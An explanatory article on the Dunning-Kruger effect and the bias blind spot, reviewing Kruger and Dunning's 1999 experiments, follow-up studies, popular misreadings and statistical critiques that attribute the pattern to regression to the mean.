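# The Dunning-Kruger effect and whether more intelligent people are less aware of their own biases

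## Two claims about ability and self-knowledge

The Dunning-Kruger effect, named after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, is the finding that the people who do worst on a task overestimate themselves most. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell University students on humour, grammar and logic. They reported that the lowest-scoring quarter did better than about 12% of their peers but thought they had done better than about 62%. People now cite the effect as proof that less able people know themselves less well.

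People often cite research on the bias blind spot as proof of the opposite claim, that more intelligent people are less aware of their own biases. The bias blind spot is the gap between how biased people say others are and how biased they say they are themselves. In 2012 the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that students with higher admission-test scores showed a slightly larger gap, and the result spread as news that clever people are worse at seeing their own faults.

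Both findings can be true. Dunning-Kruger research concerns skill at a particular task, and participants estimate how well they did at it. The 2012 result concerns cognitive ability, measured by reasoning or intelligence tests or by admission tests used in their place, and participants rated how prone they are to bias. A student who is good at tests in general but poor at grammar could fit both findings if she overestimated her grammar score and slightly underestimated how prone she is to bias compared with other people.

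One or both of these findings may have less to do with self-knowledge than they seem to. Critics argue that statistical noise produces much of the Dunning-Kruger result, and people who claim to be less biased than others may be right.

### The terms

A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that leans in a predictable direction, unlike a random slip. Anchoring is a standard example. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe it as the systematic pull of random and uninformative starting points on people's judgements. Suppose a researcher asks some people whether the tallest redwood in the world is taller than 85 feet, asks others whether it is taller than 1,000 feet, and then asks everyone how tall it is. The researcher picked both numbers, so neither is a clue. But when West and colleagues put the question to undergraduates, those who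 had met the low number guessed 118 feet on average, and those who had met the high number guessed about seven times as much. (Notice that no single answer gives the bias away. Somebody who says 118 feet might have said so anyway; the anchoring shows up in the difference between the groups.)

Metacognition is judging one's own thinking, for example whether an answer just given is right. To explain their data, Kruger and Dunning proposed that the skill needed to do a task is also the skill needed to judge how it went. This is called the dual-burden account. For example, you need to know the rules of grammar both to write a grammatical sentence and to notice that a sentence is ungrammatical, so a person who doesn't know them will make mistakes and also miss them.

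People, including Dunning, use "Dunning-Kruger effect" for both the data and the explanation, often at the same time. In an interview, Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning says many people take the effect to be just that those at the bottom don't know they are at the bottom, but that it is also the mechanism connecting their poor performance with their unawareness of it. The data are clearer under a separate name, the Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most and high scorers are closer to the truth or slightly underestimate themselves. Many critics accept this pattern but reject the dual-burden account, which is the proposed explanation.

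### Comparing an estimate with a score and with a rank

Nora, an invented student, takes a 20-question grammar quiz with the rest of her year and gets 9 questions right. Before learning her result, she estimates that she got 13 right and did better than 60 per cent of the other students. She actually did better than only 15 per cent of them.

Nora thinks her score is 4 questions higher than it is, which is overestimation. She also thinks her rank is 45 percentile points higher than it is, which is overplacement.

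A person can easily make one of these mistakes without the other. To estimate her score, Nora only needs to judge her own answers, but to estimate her rank she also needs to judge everybody else's. Suppose the quiz had been very hard, and Nora had guessed her 9 correctly but concluded that she must be near the bottom because she didn't know that most of the year got 6 or 7. Her score estimate would be perfect and her rank estimate far too low. Kruger and Dunning asked for both estimates in their logic study because, with percentiles alone, they could not have told whether people were overrating themselves or underrating their classmates. On average, participants guessed their number of right answers almost exactly (13.3 against a true 12.9), yet placed their performance at the 61st percentile. "Overconfident" can refer to either estimate in this literature, so readers should check which one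 is meant.

The average self-rating of 61 is an example of the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average of their group. If every student in a class gave an accurate percentile, the answers would average about 50, so an average of 61 means that at least one student is wrong. Kruger and Dunning list earlier examples from school students rating their leadership, business managers rating their ability as managers, and football players rating their "football sense". The average doesn't show which people are wrong, because a student who claims to be in the 80th percentile may be right.

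The bias blind spot has the same structure, with proneness to bias in place of skill. In three surveys, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002, *The Bias Blind Spot*) asked people to compare themselves with the average American, with other students on their course, or with other passengers at an airport. In each survey, people on average claimed to be less prone to a range of biases than those they were comparing themselves with. In a typical version of the measure, a researcher describes a bias such as anchoring, then asks Nora how likely she is to show it and how likely the average student at her university is to show it. If she answers 2 for herself and 4 for the average student on a six-point scale, her blind spot for anchoring is 2 points.

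Unlike the quiz, this measure doesn't include a test score. The 2-point gap can be computed without testing Nora for anchoring, so it shows only what she claims about herself. Over a whole student body, the gap does show an error, because students cannot on average be less biased than the average student.

### Three questions that people merge

How biased a person is, how biased she says she is, and whether the two match are separate questions. People often mix them up, and this causes much of the confusion about intelligent people and their biases.

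Each needs its own evidence. To learn how biased someone is, a researcher has to set tasks like the redwood question and see what happens. To learn how biased she says she is, the researcher only has to ask. Whether the two match is the hardest to find out, because it takes both kinds of evidence from the same person about the same bias, plus some way to compare them. (What rating on a six-point scale is the *correct* one for somebody whom an anchor pulls 200 feet off course?)

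The size of a person's blind spot, the gap between how biased she rates others and how biased she rates herself, is therefore a poor guide to how badly she knows herself. If anchors hardly affect her and she says so, she gets a large gap even though she is right. She can also get a gap of zero while being wrong, if anchors affect her more than most people and she rates herself as average.

Press coverage of the 2012 result shows how the two claims get merged. Jonah Lehrer's article in *The New Yorker*, headlined "Why smart people are stupid", said that intelligent people are more prone to thinking errors. Within days, readers on the forum LessWrong were criticizing it in a thread called *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* (2012). One contributor, VincentYu, pointed out that West and colleagues had written twice that more able people show less of most biases, or about the same amount.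 Their new finding was about how biased people say they are, but Lehrer reported it as a finding about how biased they are.

Another contributor raised a deeper objection. If more able people do avoid many biases, they might be right to think themselves less biased, and the researchers would need a way to tell whether they were. West and colleagues had anticipated this and had also tested their students on the biases themselves. Contributors then discussed whether a handful of tests, most of them a single question long, could settle the matter.

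The same three questions apply to Nora's quiz: how well she did, how well she says she did, and whether the two agree. Here the researcher has a score, and subtracting it from her estimate appears to answer the third question. Much of the dispute over the Dunning-Kruger pattern is about whether that subtraction measures self-knowledge when it is done on groups selected by their scores.

### Two popular misreadings

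Many people take the Dunning-Kruger effect to be about stupid people. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, note that popular accounts often present it in terms of general intelligence. Their prime example is a video clip in which the comedian John Cleese explains that stupid people are too stupid to know they are stupid.

Kruger and Dunning ruled this reading out in their first footnote. By "incompetent" they meant less competent than one's peers in a specific domain, as a matter of degree, and they made no claim about how the same people would do in other domains. The bottom quarter in these studies also came from a group of Cornell undergraduates, who had got through a selective admissions process and would have looked able in most other groups.

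Kruger and Dunning expected the effect only where knowing about a skill is nearly the same as having it, as in grammar or logic. A golfer, by contrast, can understand the game well and still hit the ball into the trees, and can see that the shot was bad. People also need some minimum knowledge before they can overrate themselves. For example, hardly anyone believes they can translate Slovenian proverbs without having learned Slovenian. Dunning told the science writer Jonathan Jarry, in an article from McGill University (2021), that the effect has more to do with being misinformed than with being uninformed. In Jarry's example, a person asked for the boiling point of mercury usually knows that they don't know, while a person asked for the capital of Scotland may confidently say Glasgow.

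On this view, everyone is prone to the effect in some area. "The effect is about us, not them," Dunning told Jarry, and in the Nautilus interview he said his biggest regret is that people use its name to insult others. An intelligent person who has just taken up contract law or bread-making is as prone to it as anyone else.

The other misreading appears in a graph of confidence against competence that is easy to find by searching online for the Dunning-Kruger effect. Confidence rises almost at once to a peak, "Mount Stupid", where people who know next to nothing are more confident than anyone else on the chart. It then drops into a "Valley of Despair" and climbs slowly towards expertise. Know Your Meme's *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, credits one well-known version to a 2014 web article by Joseph Paris, which named the stages.

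The curve is not based on the 1999 data or any other data. McIntosh and Della Sala print it beside a real graph from the paper and call the mountain an artistic invention. The real graphs show the average self-estimate of each of four groups of participants, divided by score. The result is a fairly flat line that rises a little towards the right, with no mountain. In the logic study, the bottom quarter put their performance at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter put theirs at the 68th. So the worst performers were a little less confident than the best, but much more *over*confident, because their estimates were far above their actual performance.

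This mistake is easy to make. The Know Your Meme entry states that the lowest scorers were the most confident, directly above all four original graphs, which show otherwise. BS King, a blogger quoted in the same entry, more accurately describes the effect as closer to "subpar people thinking they're middle of the pack" than to ignorant people thinking they are experts.

Another, less noticed mismatch is that the Mount Stupid curve describes one person learning over time, while the 1999 graphs compare different people who took the same test. Kruger and Dunning never followed anyone from novice to expert.

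Dunning and Carmen Sanchez later studied how confidence changes with learning, and their results are the closest the curve has to real support. In four of the six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), participants learned from experience to make judgements from uncertain cues, in one case diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. Participants were not overconfident as complete beginners, but after just a few cases they formed bold, error-filled theories of how the task worked, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this a "beginner's bubble". As further cases corrected those theories, confidence levelled off while performance kept improving, and then confidence began to rise again.

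So the idea that a little learning is dangerous has some support, and *The psychology of being a beginner* (2022), a review article, accordingly separates "rank beginners", who have acquired no knowledge, from "experienced beginners", who have some. But Sanchez and Dunning found that confidence levels off where the meme shows it falling. Their bubble is a gap between confidence and performance, so it isn't evidence that beginners are more confident than experts. Dunning's more recent work suggests that beginners are less confident in one respect. He told Nautilus that experts are better than novices at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones, but that when experts are wrong, they are even more confident than novices that they are right.

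## Kruger and Dunning's experiments of 1999

All four studies in Kruger and Dunning's paper followed the same basic plan. Cornell undergraduates took a test for course credit, then estimated their percentile rank among their fellow students, from 0 (the bottom) through 50 (average) to 99 (the top). The researchers sorted the students into quarters by score and compared each quarter's average estimate with its actual standing.

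As an article in Scientific American explains, people in the bottom quarter of any group outscore about 12.5 per cent of it on average because of how percentiles work. Their average standing was therefore known before the experiments, which tested where they would place themselves.

### The four tests

The first test measured sense of humour. The researchers collected 30 jokes, some by Woody Allen and some from a book of "really silly" pet jokes, and emailed professional comedians, eight of whom rated each joke from 1 to 11. One comedian's ratings didn't agree with anybody else's, so the researchers dropped them. Then 65 students rated the same jokes. The researchers scored each student by how closely her ratings matched the comedians', and each student estimated her own percentile for "ability to recognize what's funny". The bottom quarter put themselves at the 58th percentile, while the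 top quarter put themselves too low.

A student who disagrees with seven comedians about what is funny may just have different taste, so Kruger and Dunning next used questions with definite right answers. In the second study, 45 students from one psychology course answered 20 logical reasoning questions from a preparation guide for the US law school admission test. They estimated how their general logical ability ranked in the class, how their test score ranked, and how many questions they had got right. The bottom quarter, just 11 students, scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed their score at the 62nd and their general ability at the 68th.

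The worst and best students gave almost the same estimate of how many answers they had right. The bottom quarter estimated 14.2 and got 9.6, while the top quarter estimated 14.0 and got 16.9. Across the whole sample, the correlations between estimates and true scores (.05 to .19) were too weak to distinguish from zero. Hardly anyone in this study knew how they had done, and the bottom quarter were further off than the top quarter because their true score was further from 14.

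In the third study, 84 students took a grammar test of 20 sentences. Each sentence had an underlined part that the student had to accept or replace with one of four rewordings. These students had a better idea of how many they had got right, and their estimates correlated .54 with their scores. The bottom quarter still guessed 12.9 on average when they had got 9.2 right. The top quarter guessed 16.9 and got 16.4.

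For the fourth study, 140 students did ten versions of a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Each puzzle shows four cards, for example A, 7, B and 4, and gives a rule, such as that any card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, since the A might have an even number on its back and the 4 might have a vowel. Nothing on the back of the 7 could break the rule, though it is a tempting card to turn over. Students in the bottom quarter got an average of 0.3 puzzles right, and thought they had got 5.5. Everyone in the top quarter got all ten right.

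The table gives the percentiles for all four studies, with the estimates for general ability and for the test score side by side.

| Study | Students | Bottom quarter: true rank | Ability estimate | Score estimate | Top quarter: true rank | Ability estimate | Score estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | not asked | about 87 | too low | not asked |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 68 | 62 | 86 | 74 | 68 |
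| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 61 | 89 | 72 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 55 | 53 | 90 | 76 | 79 |

The groups were small, but the pattern was the same each time. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths have since repeated the work on a large scale in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*.

### The dual-burden account

To see how the dual-burden account explains the bottom quarter's estimates, suppose Nora believes that "between you and I" is correct English. On a grammar quiz, she leaves the phrase unchanged and loses a mark. When she later estimates how well she did, she can check that answer only against the belief that produced it, so it still looks right. She chose the option that seemed most reasonable to her on every question, so she concludes that most of her answers were right, and therefore that she did well compared with other people. A student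 who knows more grammar makes fewer mistakes like this and so has fewer to overlook, which is why the gap between estimate and score should shrink as scores rise.

Kruger and Dunning open their paper with the example of McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two Pittsburgh banks in 1995 without a disguise and couldn't believe it when police showed him the surveillance tapes. He had rubbed lemon juice on his face, apparently thinking it made him invisible to cameras. This belief led him to go in undisguised and also kept him from seeing anything wrong with the plan.

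Kruger and Dunning didn't think this was the only reason people overrate themselves. The bottom quarter placed themselves about 50 percentile points too high on average, but the other three quarters, taken together, were also just over 6 points too high, which Kruger and Dunning acknowledged their account could not explain. They listed wishful thinking and selective memory among the other likely causes.

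The account also doesn't explain why top scorers rank themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning proposed a separate cause for that, the false-consensus effect, or the tendency to assume that other people respond as you do. On this explanation, top scorers misjudge other people's performance rather than their own, unlike low scorers. Someone who finds a grammar test easy knows roughly how many questions she got right, but she assumes that her classmates found it easy too, so she thinks her score is ordinary.

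Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) checked this by calculation in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, a follow-up that Kruger and Dunning co-wrote. They took the logic, grammar and card studies from 1999 and added a university exam. In each, participants had estimated their own score, the average score and their rank. The researchers used these estimates to work out how much weight people gave to each score when estimating their rank. They then calculated what rank people would have claimed if they had known either their own true score or the true average.

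Bottom scorers placed their test performance at the 58th percentile on average, when it was actually at the 13th. If they had known their own score, they would have placed it at the 28th, which is still too high. Knowing the true average score would have made them less accurate, raising their estimate to the 63rd, because they had overestimated other people's scores too. This fits the idea that their main error was in judging their own performance.

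The result for top scorers is more mixed. They placed themselves at the 74th percentile when they were at the 88th. Knowing their own score would have moved their estimate to the 79th, and knowing the average would have moved it to the 80th. They overestimated the average by 13 percentage points and underestimated their own score by about 6, but the two mistakes lowered their estimated rank by about the same amount. The false-consensus explanation doesn't fit the 1999 logical reasoning study at all, because top scorers there guessed that the average student got 63.7 per cent of the questions right, and the true figure was 64.7. They ranked themselves too low because they had undercounted their own right answers.

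### Marking other people's tests

Kruger and Dunning thought two further experiments supported their explanation over its rivals. For the first, they invited back the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters of the grammar study four to six weeks earlier, and all 36 came. Each student marked five classmates' tests, judging how many answers were right on each. The five tests had the same average and spread as the full set, and the researchers told the students so. The students then looked at their own tests again and gave new estimates of how they had done.

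If people who lack a skill can't recognize that skill, they should also misjudge other people's work, where their own pride isn't at stake. The bottom quarter did misjudge it, giving marks on the five tests that were off by a total of 17.4 questions, compared with 9.2 for the top quarter.

Looking at classmates' answers should also help the top quarter, who can see the mistakes in other tests and realize that their own were unusually good, but not the bottom quarter, who can't see those mistakes. Dunning (2011), in the review *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, reprints the ratings from before and after. The top quarter raised the estimated rank of their test from the 70th percentile to the 80th, still short of the true 89th. They didn't change their estimates of how many questions they had got right, which is what the false-consensus explanation predicts, since they had only learned something about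 other people. The bottom quarter raised their estimated rank from the 61st percentile to the 65th, which is the wrong direction, though the change was small enough to be chance.

This experiment had no comparison group that re-rated itself without marking anything, so the top quarter might have raised their estimates anyway. This seems unlikely, because top scorers in the card study who did an unrelated task before re-rating themselves didn't change their estimates. Dunning describes a similar result among medical students who watched videotapes of other students interviewing patients. The best interviewers raised their self-ratings, while the worst did not change theirs.

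The poor marking is weaker evidence than it looks. Marking a grammar test takes knowledge of grammar, so students who are bad at grammar were more or less bound to be worse at it. This is the dual-burden account's claim about grammar, and it is surely right that people need the skill to judge the work. But that doesn't show how much of the bottom quarter's 50-point error comes from lacking the skill, and how much comes from whatever makes nearly everyone put themselves around the 60th or 70th percentile.

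### Teaching the missing logic

Kruger and Dunning called their other experiment, part of the card study, the "best acid test" of their idea. The comparisons so far had been between people who were already skilled and people who weren't, and the two groups could also differ in many other ways. In this experiment, the researchers changed the participants' skill themselves.

All 140 students did the ten card puzzles and estimated their score and rank. Then 70 of them, picked at random, worked through a short packet that taught them how to test rules of this kind. The other 70 spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Afterwards everyone marked each answer on their own test as right or wrong and estimated both again.

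The lesson came after the test, so it couldn't change anybody's score. If low scorers overestimated themselves only because researchers had selected them for their low scores (the objection from regression to the mean), the lesson should not have changed their estimates.

The lesson made a large difference. The 19 students in the bottom quarter who got it lowered their average estimate of how many puzzles they had right from 5.3 to 1.0, which was not reliably different from their actual score. They also lowered their estimate of how their test score ranked, from the 51st percentile to the 32nd. The 18 bottom-quarter students who got the unrelated task did not change their estimated ranks, and they raised their estimated number of right answers from 5.8 to 6.3.

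The students who had just learned the logic also lowered their ratings of their general logical ability, from the 55th percentile to the 44th. Dunning points out that, if anything, they were now better at logic than before.

Kruger and Dunning chose at random who got the lesson, so the experiment is good evidence that these students missed their mistakes because they didn't know the logic. It also counts against the idea that they knew how badly they had done and didn't want to admit it, since they admitted to nearly all of their mistakes once they could see them.

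But the lesson changed both how well students could do the puzzles and how well they thought they had done them. All ten puzzles work the same way, so students who learned to solve them could largely mark their own tests. Low scorers' estimates would therefore have improved whether they had been unusually bad judges of their own work beforehand or had been guessing like everyone else.

The top quarter's results make this harder to dismiss. Those who had the lesson also became more accurate, raising their estimate of their test's rank from the 78th percentile to the 87th, close to the true figure of 90. Kruger and Dunning hadn't predicted this, and suggested that the lesson had confirmed to these students that their reasoning was correct. That is probably true, but it means the top scorers had been unsure too. Both groups lacked information about their answers, and their estimates improved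 when they got it.

In a further analysis, the researchers measured metacognitive skill by counting how many of ten answers each student correctly marked as right or wrong. Bottom-quarter students who had the lesson averaged 9.3, and those who did not averaged 3.5. Students with lower counts overestimated themselves more, and once the researchers took the count into account, the lesson itself no longer predicted how inaccurate bottom-quarter students' self-estimates were. This appears to support the researchers' conclusion that the lesson worked by improving metacognition.

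For this group, though, the count and the overestimate are nearly the same number. Take a student who got all ten puzzles wrong and believes that six are right. She has overestimated her score by six, and she has marked exactly four answers correctly. If she believes that eight are right, she has overestimated by eight and marked two correctly. The bottom quarter got almost everything wrong, so it would be strange if the two measures *didn't* go together. (The link with their percentile estimates is less automatic, but those estimates also depend heavily on how many answers a student thinks she got right.)

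The card puzzles are also unusual because people who fail at them often fail in a consistent way. Dunning describes a later analysis of the same data, which picked out the students who had each used a single method on all ten puzzles. Of these, 28 got every puzzle right and 8 got every puzzle wrong. The first group thought they had 8.9 right on average, and the second group thought they had 8.3. The 8 students had consistently followed a wrong rule. This is a vivid example of the dual burden, but because these students were misinformed, it may not apply to people who simply don't know the answer.

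A researcher would need to improve skill or self-judgement without improving the other to separate their effects. This should be impossible for a task like this one under the dual-burden account, because both draw on the same knowledge. The experiment can therefore show that this knowledge is enough to correct people's estimates, but not that a special weakness in judging their own work initially set low scorers apart.

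### Exams, debates and money

By 2008 critics had attributed the pattern to regression to the mean and to how easy or hard a task seems. Ehrlinger and colleagues therefore looked for it in tests that people were taking anyway. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) answers the regression objection by citing studies in which the pattern remains after a correction for noisy tests.

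In one case, 124 students estimated their percentile rank and score on a psychology exam in a short questionnaire before handing in their papers. The bottom quarter ranked at the 15th percentile but placed their performance at the 61st. They thought they had scored 30.4 points out of 40, but they had scored 22.2. The top quarter ranked at the 87th percentile, placed themselves at the 73rd, and estimated their score to within about two points.

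Another setting was a debating tournament at Cornell, where teams went through six preliminary rounds without learning any results. After each round, debaters wrote down whether they thought they had won. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59 per cent of their debates but had won 22 per cent. The top debaters also overestimated their wins, guessing 95 per cent when they had won 77 per cent, but they guessed the scores the judges gave them almost exactly.

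The students who did poorly at grammar in 1999 had been getting marks for their English since childhood, yet they still badly misjudged their ability. Kruger and Dunning suggested that people rarely hear blunt criticism and can always blame failure on effort or luck, since success requires both as well as skill. Even regular marks may not help much. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite a study that followed a class through a semester of exams, in which the good students got better at predicting their results and the weakest did not.

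Ehrlinger and colleagues tested three times whether low scorers know they have done badly and would say so if they had a reason to. In one test, 46 people at a shooting competition, with an average of 34 years' experience of firearms, took a ten-question quiz on gun knowledge and safety. Some of them could double their $5 payment if their confidence in their answers matched their accuracy. The offer didn't make their self-assessments more accurate, and there were signs that it made the worst scorers more overconfident, though the bottom quarter was only about eight people.

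The researchers then gave 57 students a 20-question logic test and offered some of them $100 for guessing their number of right answers exactly, or $30 for coming within 5 per cent. The experimenter showed them the hundred-dollar bills. Nobody won the $100, only two students won the $30, and low scorers overestimated themselves as much with the offer as without it. In the last experiment, some students expected a professor to question them about their answers afterwards, and this didn't make their estimates more accurate either.

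These results make it hard to believe that low scorers are just saving face. But the good students couldn't win the $100 either. The experiment suggests that the students as a whole lacked the information they needed, which money can't supply.

People also act on these estimates when they have something to lose. Dunning reports an experiment by Ferraro, who sold students insurance on their final exam. For 10 exam points, students could buy a policy that returned 20 if they finished in the bottom half of the class. For 4 points, they could buy one that returned 8 if they finished between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The first policy covered twice as much of the class and returned more points, but twice as many students bought the second, and over 80 per cent of them finished in the bottom half.

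## Is the pattern a statistical artefact?

In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), the psychologists Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller proposed a simpler explanation of the 1999 results. They argued that two tendencies alone could produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern: people judge their own performance imprecisely, and most think they are better than average. They repeated the experiment and got the same lopsided errors, but found no evidence that any of the variables they tried explained the link between low scores and inflated self-estimates. When they corrected for either tendency, the errors were no longer lopsided.

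The noise-plus-bias account holds that everyone's self-estimates are imprecise and somewhat too high, and that low scorers have no special blindness to their own ability. The imprecision matters because of regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people picked for an extreme value on one are on average less extreme on the other. McIntosh and Della Sala give the example of height and weight. Among 100 people, the 25 shortest will not also be the 25 lightest, so as a group they rank higher for weight than for height, and the tallest 25 rank lower for weight than for height. The imperfect correlation between the two measures is enough to explain this pattern, so there is no need for a separate reason why short people seem heavy for their height.

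In the 1999 studies, self-estimates were only loosely related to scores, so the bottom quarter's self-estimates were bound to be less extreme than their scores.

### A group with no special blindness

Suppose a large group of people take an IQ test, on which the average is 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) is 15. Each person also estimates their own IQ. These estimates are as spread out as the scores, and the two correlate at 0.3, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, people overestimate their IQ by 7.5 points, or half a standard deviation.

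With these numbers, self-ratings rise by an average of 0.3 points for each extra point of IQ. The bottom quarter of the group has an average IQ of 81, 19 points below the mean, so their average self-rating is about 102, only about 6 points below the group's average of 107.5. The top quarter has an average IQ of 119 and an average self-rating of about 113.

| Quarter of the group | Average IQ | Average self-rating | Average error |
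|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 81 | 102 | +21 |
| Second | 95 | 106 | +11 |
| Third | 105 | 109 | +4 |
| Top | 119 | 113 | −6 |

A chart of this table would look much like the ones from 1999, even though the same rule produced everyone's self-rating. Imprecision raises the bottom quarter's ratings by about 13 points, and the general bias adds another 7.5. In the top quarter, imprecision lowers ratings by about 13 points, but the general bias offsets more than half of that, so high scorers look like better judges of themselves.

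The correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, pooled 278 correlations between self-assessed and measured intelligence, from 115 samples with 36,833 people, and got an average of 0.30. The bias of half a standard deviation is a convenient figure. It would lead a person of average intelligence to think she was at the 69th percentile.

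Similar arithmetic explains why people's errors go with their scores. An error here is a self-rating minus a score, so the score is part of the error, with a minus sign in front of it. Write S for the score and R for the self-rating, measure both in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between them. The covariance of the error with the score is then r − 1, and the standard deviation of the error is √(2(1 − r)). Dividing the one by the other gives:

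correlation of error with score = −√((1 − r)/2)

The general bias adds the same amount to every error, so it doesn't affect the correlation between error and score. At r = 0.3 that correlation is −0.59. If people rated themselves at random, it would be −0.71. Even at r = 0.9, which is higher than any correlation in Patzl and colleagues' collection, it would be −0.22. These figures assume that self-ratings and scores are equally spread out. If they aren't, the correlation is still negative unless self-ratings are much more spread out than scores, by a factor of more than three when r is 0.3. So if low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, that alone shows only that people don't know their scores exactly.

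The limits of the scale can also contribute to the pattern. McIntosh and Della Sala point out that on a bounded scale such as a percentile, somebody at the bottom can only overestimate their position. Krajč and Ortmann proposed in 2008 that students at selective universities bunch at the low end of the range of skill, and that random errors combined with the limits of the scale could then produce the pattern. Schlösser and colleagues replied that such bunching is rare and would explain only a small part of the pattern where it does occur.

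### Luck on the test and poor self-knowledge

Scores and self-estimates can correlate weakly because the test measures skill poorly, or because people don't know how skilled they are. Both cause regression to the mean, and critics often call the result an artefact in either case, but it is one only when the cause is an unreliable test.

Suppose two students, Nora and Omar, each know enough grammar to get 11 out of 20 on a typical quiz, and each thinks they got 13 on this one. Nora got 9 because the quiz happened to include two questions on a rule she had never learned, while Omar got 13 because the questions suited him. A researcher would put Nora among the weaker students and record an overestimate of 4, but put Omar among the stronger students and record a perfect self-estimate. The difference between them is entirely luck and would disappear over a long enough series of quizzes.

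The economists Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, worked out how much trouble this causes. They treat a test score as skill plus luck. Bad luck lowers the score and raises the overestimate by the same amount, so it makes a person look less skilled and more overconfident at once. If β is the true change in overconfidence for each extra point of skill, then the change that a researcher measures is off by

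−(1 + β) × (variance of luck ÷ variance of scores).

For example, if half the variance in scores is luck and overconfidence is unrelated to skill, so that β is zero, the researcher will still find that each extra point on the test goes with half a point less overestimation.

This formula applies when people predict their score before the test. People who estimate it afterwards may know about some of their luck and allow for it (Nora might remember being stumped by those two questions). Feld and colleagues show that this probably makes the artefact smaller but doesn't remove it, since people rarely know, for instance, which of their guesses were right.

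Now suppose that the IQ test in the worked example measured intelligence perfectly, and the correlation with self-ratings was still 0.3. The error shown in the table would then be real, and not a result of flaws in the test. People in the bottom quarter would believe that they were slightly above average when they were well below it. They would have no special deficit, though, because the top quarter would judge their own intelligence just as imprecisely.

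For intelligence, most of the regression is probably of this real kind. If 90 per cent of the variance in IQ scores reflects ability and the rest is luck, removing the luck would raise the correlation only from 0.30 to about 0.32. Luck affects scores on short quizzes more. Feld and colleagues report that when Krueger and Mueller gave people two versions of a test, scores on the two correlated at just 0.56 for the easy test and 0.17 for the difficult one.

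A crude question about ability can also weaken the correlation between people's self-ratings and their test results. In Patzl and colleagues' meta-analysis, 193 of the 278 correlations used a single self-rating. The average correlation was 0.35 when people compared themselves with a specific group and 0.25 when they used an absolute scale, but this difference was no longer reliable after controlling for other features of the studies. The kind of ability mattered more, with self-ratings correlating 0.43 with test results for numerical ability and 0.25 for spatial ability. This may be because school gives people plenty of feedback on arithmetic but hardly any on rotating shapes in their heads.

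Being vague about your own ability isn't necessarily irrational either. The LessWrong post *You're probably overestimating how well you understand* cites simulations by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, which reproduce typical Dunning-Kruger results from two assumptions. One is that people place themselves closer to the average than they really are, which Clearer Thinking says could be a rational response to having little evidence of their skill.

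If the people in the IQ example were perfectly rational, and their unbiased self-ratings correlated at 0.3 with their scores, the bottom quarter would rate themselves 98 on average and the top quarter 102. The bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by 17 points. But the people who rated themselves 98 would have an average IQ of exactly 98, so nobody could have made better use of what they knew. Low scorers can therefore overestimate themselves much more than high scorers do without anyone reasoning badly.

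### The "autocorrelation" essay

In a 2022 essay on the blog Economics from the Top Down, the political economist Blair Fix argues that the effect has "nothing to do with human psychology" and is an example of autocorrelation, by which he means correlating a variable with itself. Statisticians usually use the word for a series of measurements that correlates with its own earlier values. When a researcher compares scores with errors in self-assessment, the score appears on both sides, so a relationship between them is guaranteed.

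Fix is right about the algebra, as the formula above shows, but the conclusion about psychology doesn't follow from it. If a weather forecaster predicts 15 degrees every day, her error is 15 minus the actual temperature, so it has a perfect negative correlation with the temperature. She is a terrible forecaster, and her predictions are too warm in winter, even though you could dismiss the correlation as the temperature correlating with itself.

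The usual reply to Fix is that random self-ratings do reproduce much of the pattern, but people who rated themselves at random would have no idea how able they were, which would be a remarkable fact about human psychology. The nearly flat line of self-estimates in the 1999 charts also doesn't depend on any subtraction. That flatness needs explaining, and its degree depends on both how much people know about themselves and how good the test is.

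An important part of Fix's argument still holds. A sloping chart of errors can't show that low scorers are worse at judging themselves than high scorers, because it would slope even if both groups were equally good at it.

### Sorting students by their earlier grades

One way to remove the artefact is to rank people with one test and calculate their errors with another. Nora's bad luck on one quiz would then raise her overestimate without also pushing her into a lower group. Krueger and Mueller did this, and it may be why they found no effect. But Feld and colleagues point out that Krueger and Mueller's tests were so unreliable that the scores used for ranking were largely luck as well. Ranking people this way will hide a real difference between skilled and unskilled people as well as a false one.

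Feld and colleagues had a better measure for the ranking. Four weeks before an exam at Maastricht University, they asked economics students to predict their grades on a scale from 0 to 10. Students whose predictions were within a quarter of a point of their actual grade could win a €20 voucher. The researchers also had the students' first-year grade averages, typically based on eight courses, the last graded eight months before the exam. They had complete data for 67 students.

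On average, students predicted 7.07 and got 6.45. When the researchers compared overestimates with exam grades, each extra grade point went with 0.77 points less overestimation. They then repeated the comparison using exam grades predicted from each student's first-year average. This instrumental-variable estimate works if luck in the first year is unrelated to luck on the exam. The figure fell to 0.60, so luck on the exam had accounted for about a fifth of the original slope.

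The students' predictions varied much less than their grades. The standard deviation was 0.86 for predictions and 2.01 for grades, and half the class predicted a grade between 6.5 and 7.5. A student whose skill was one grade point higher than another's predicted a grade only about 0.4 points higher.

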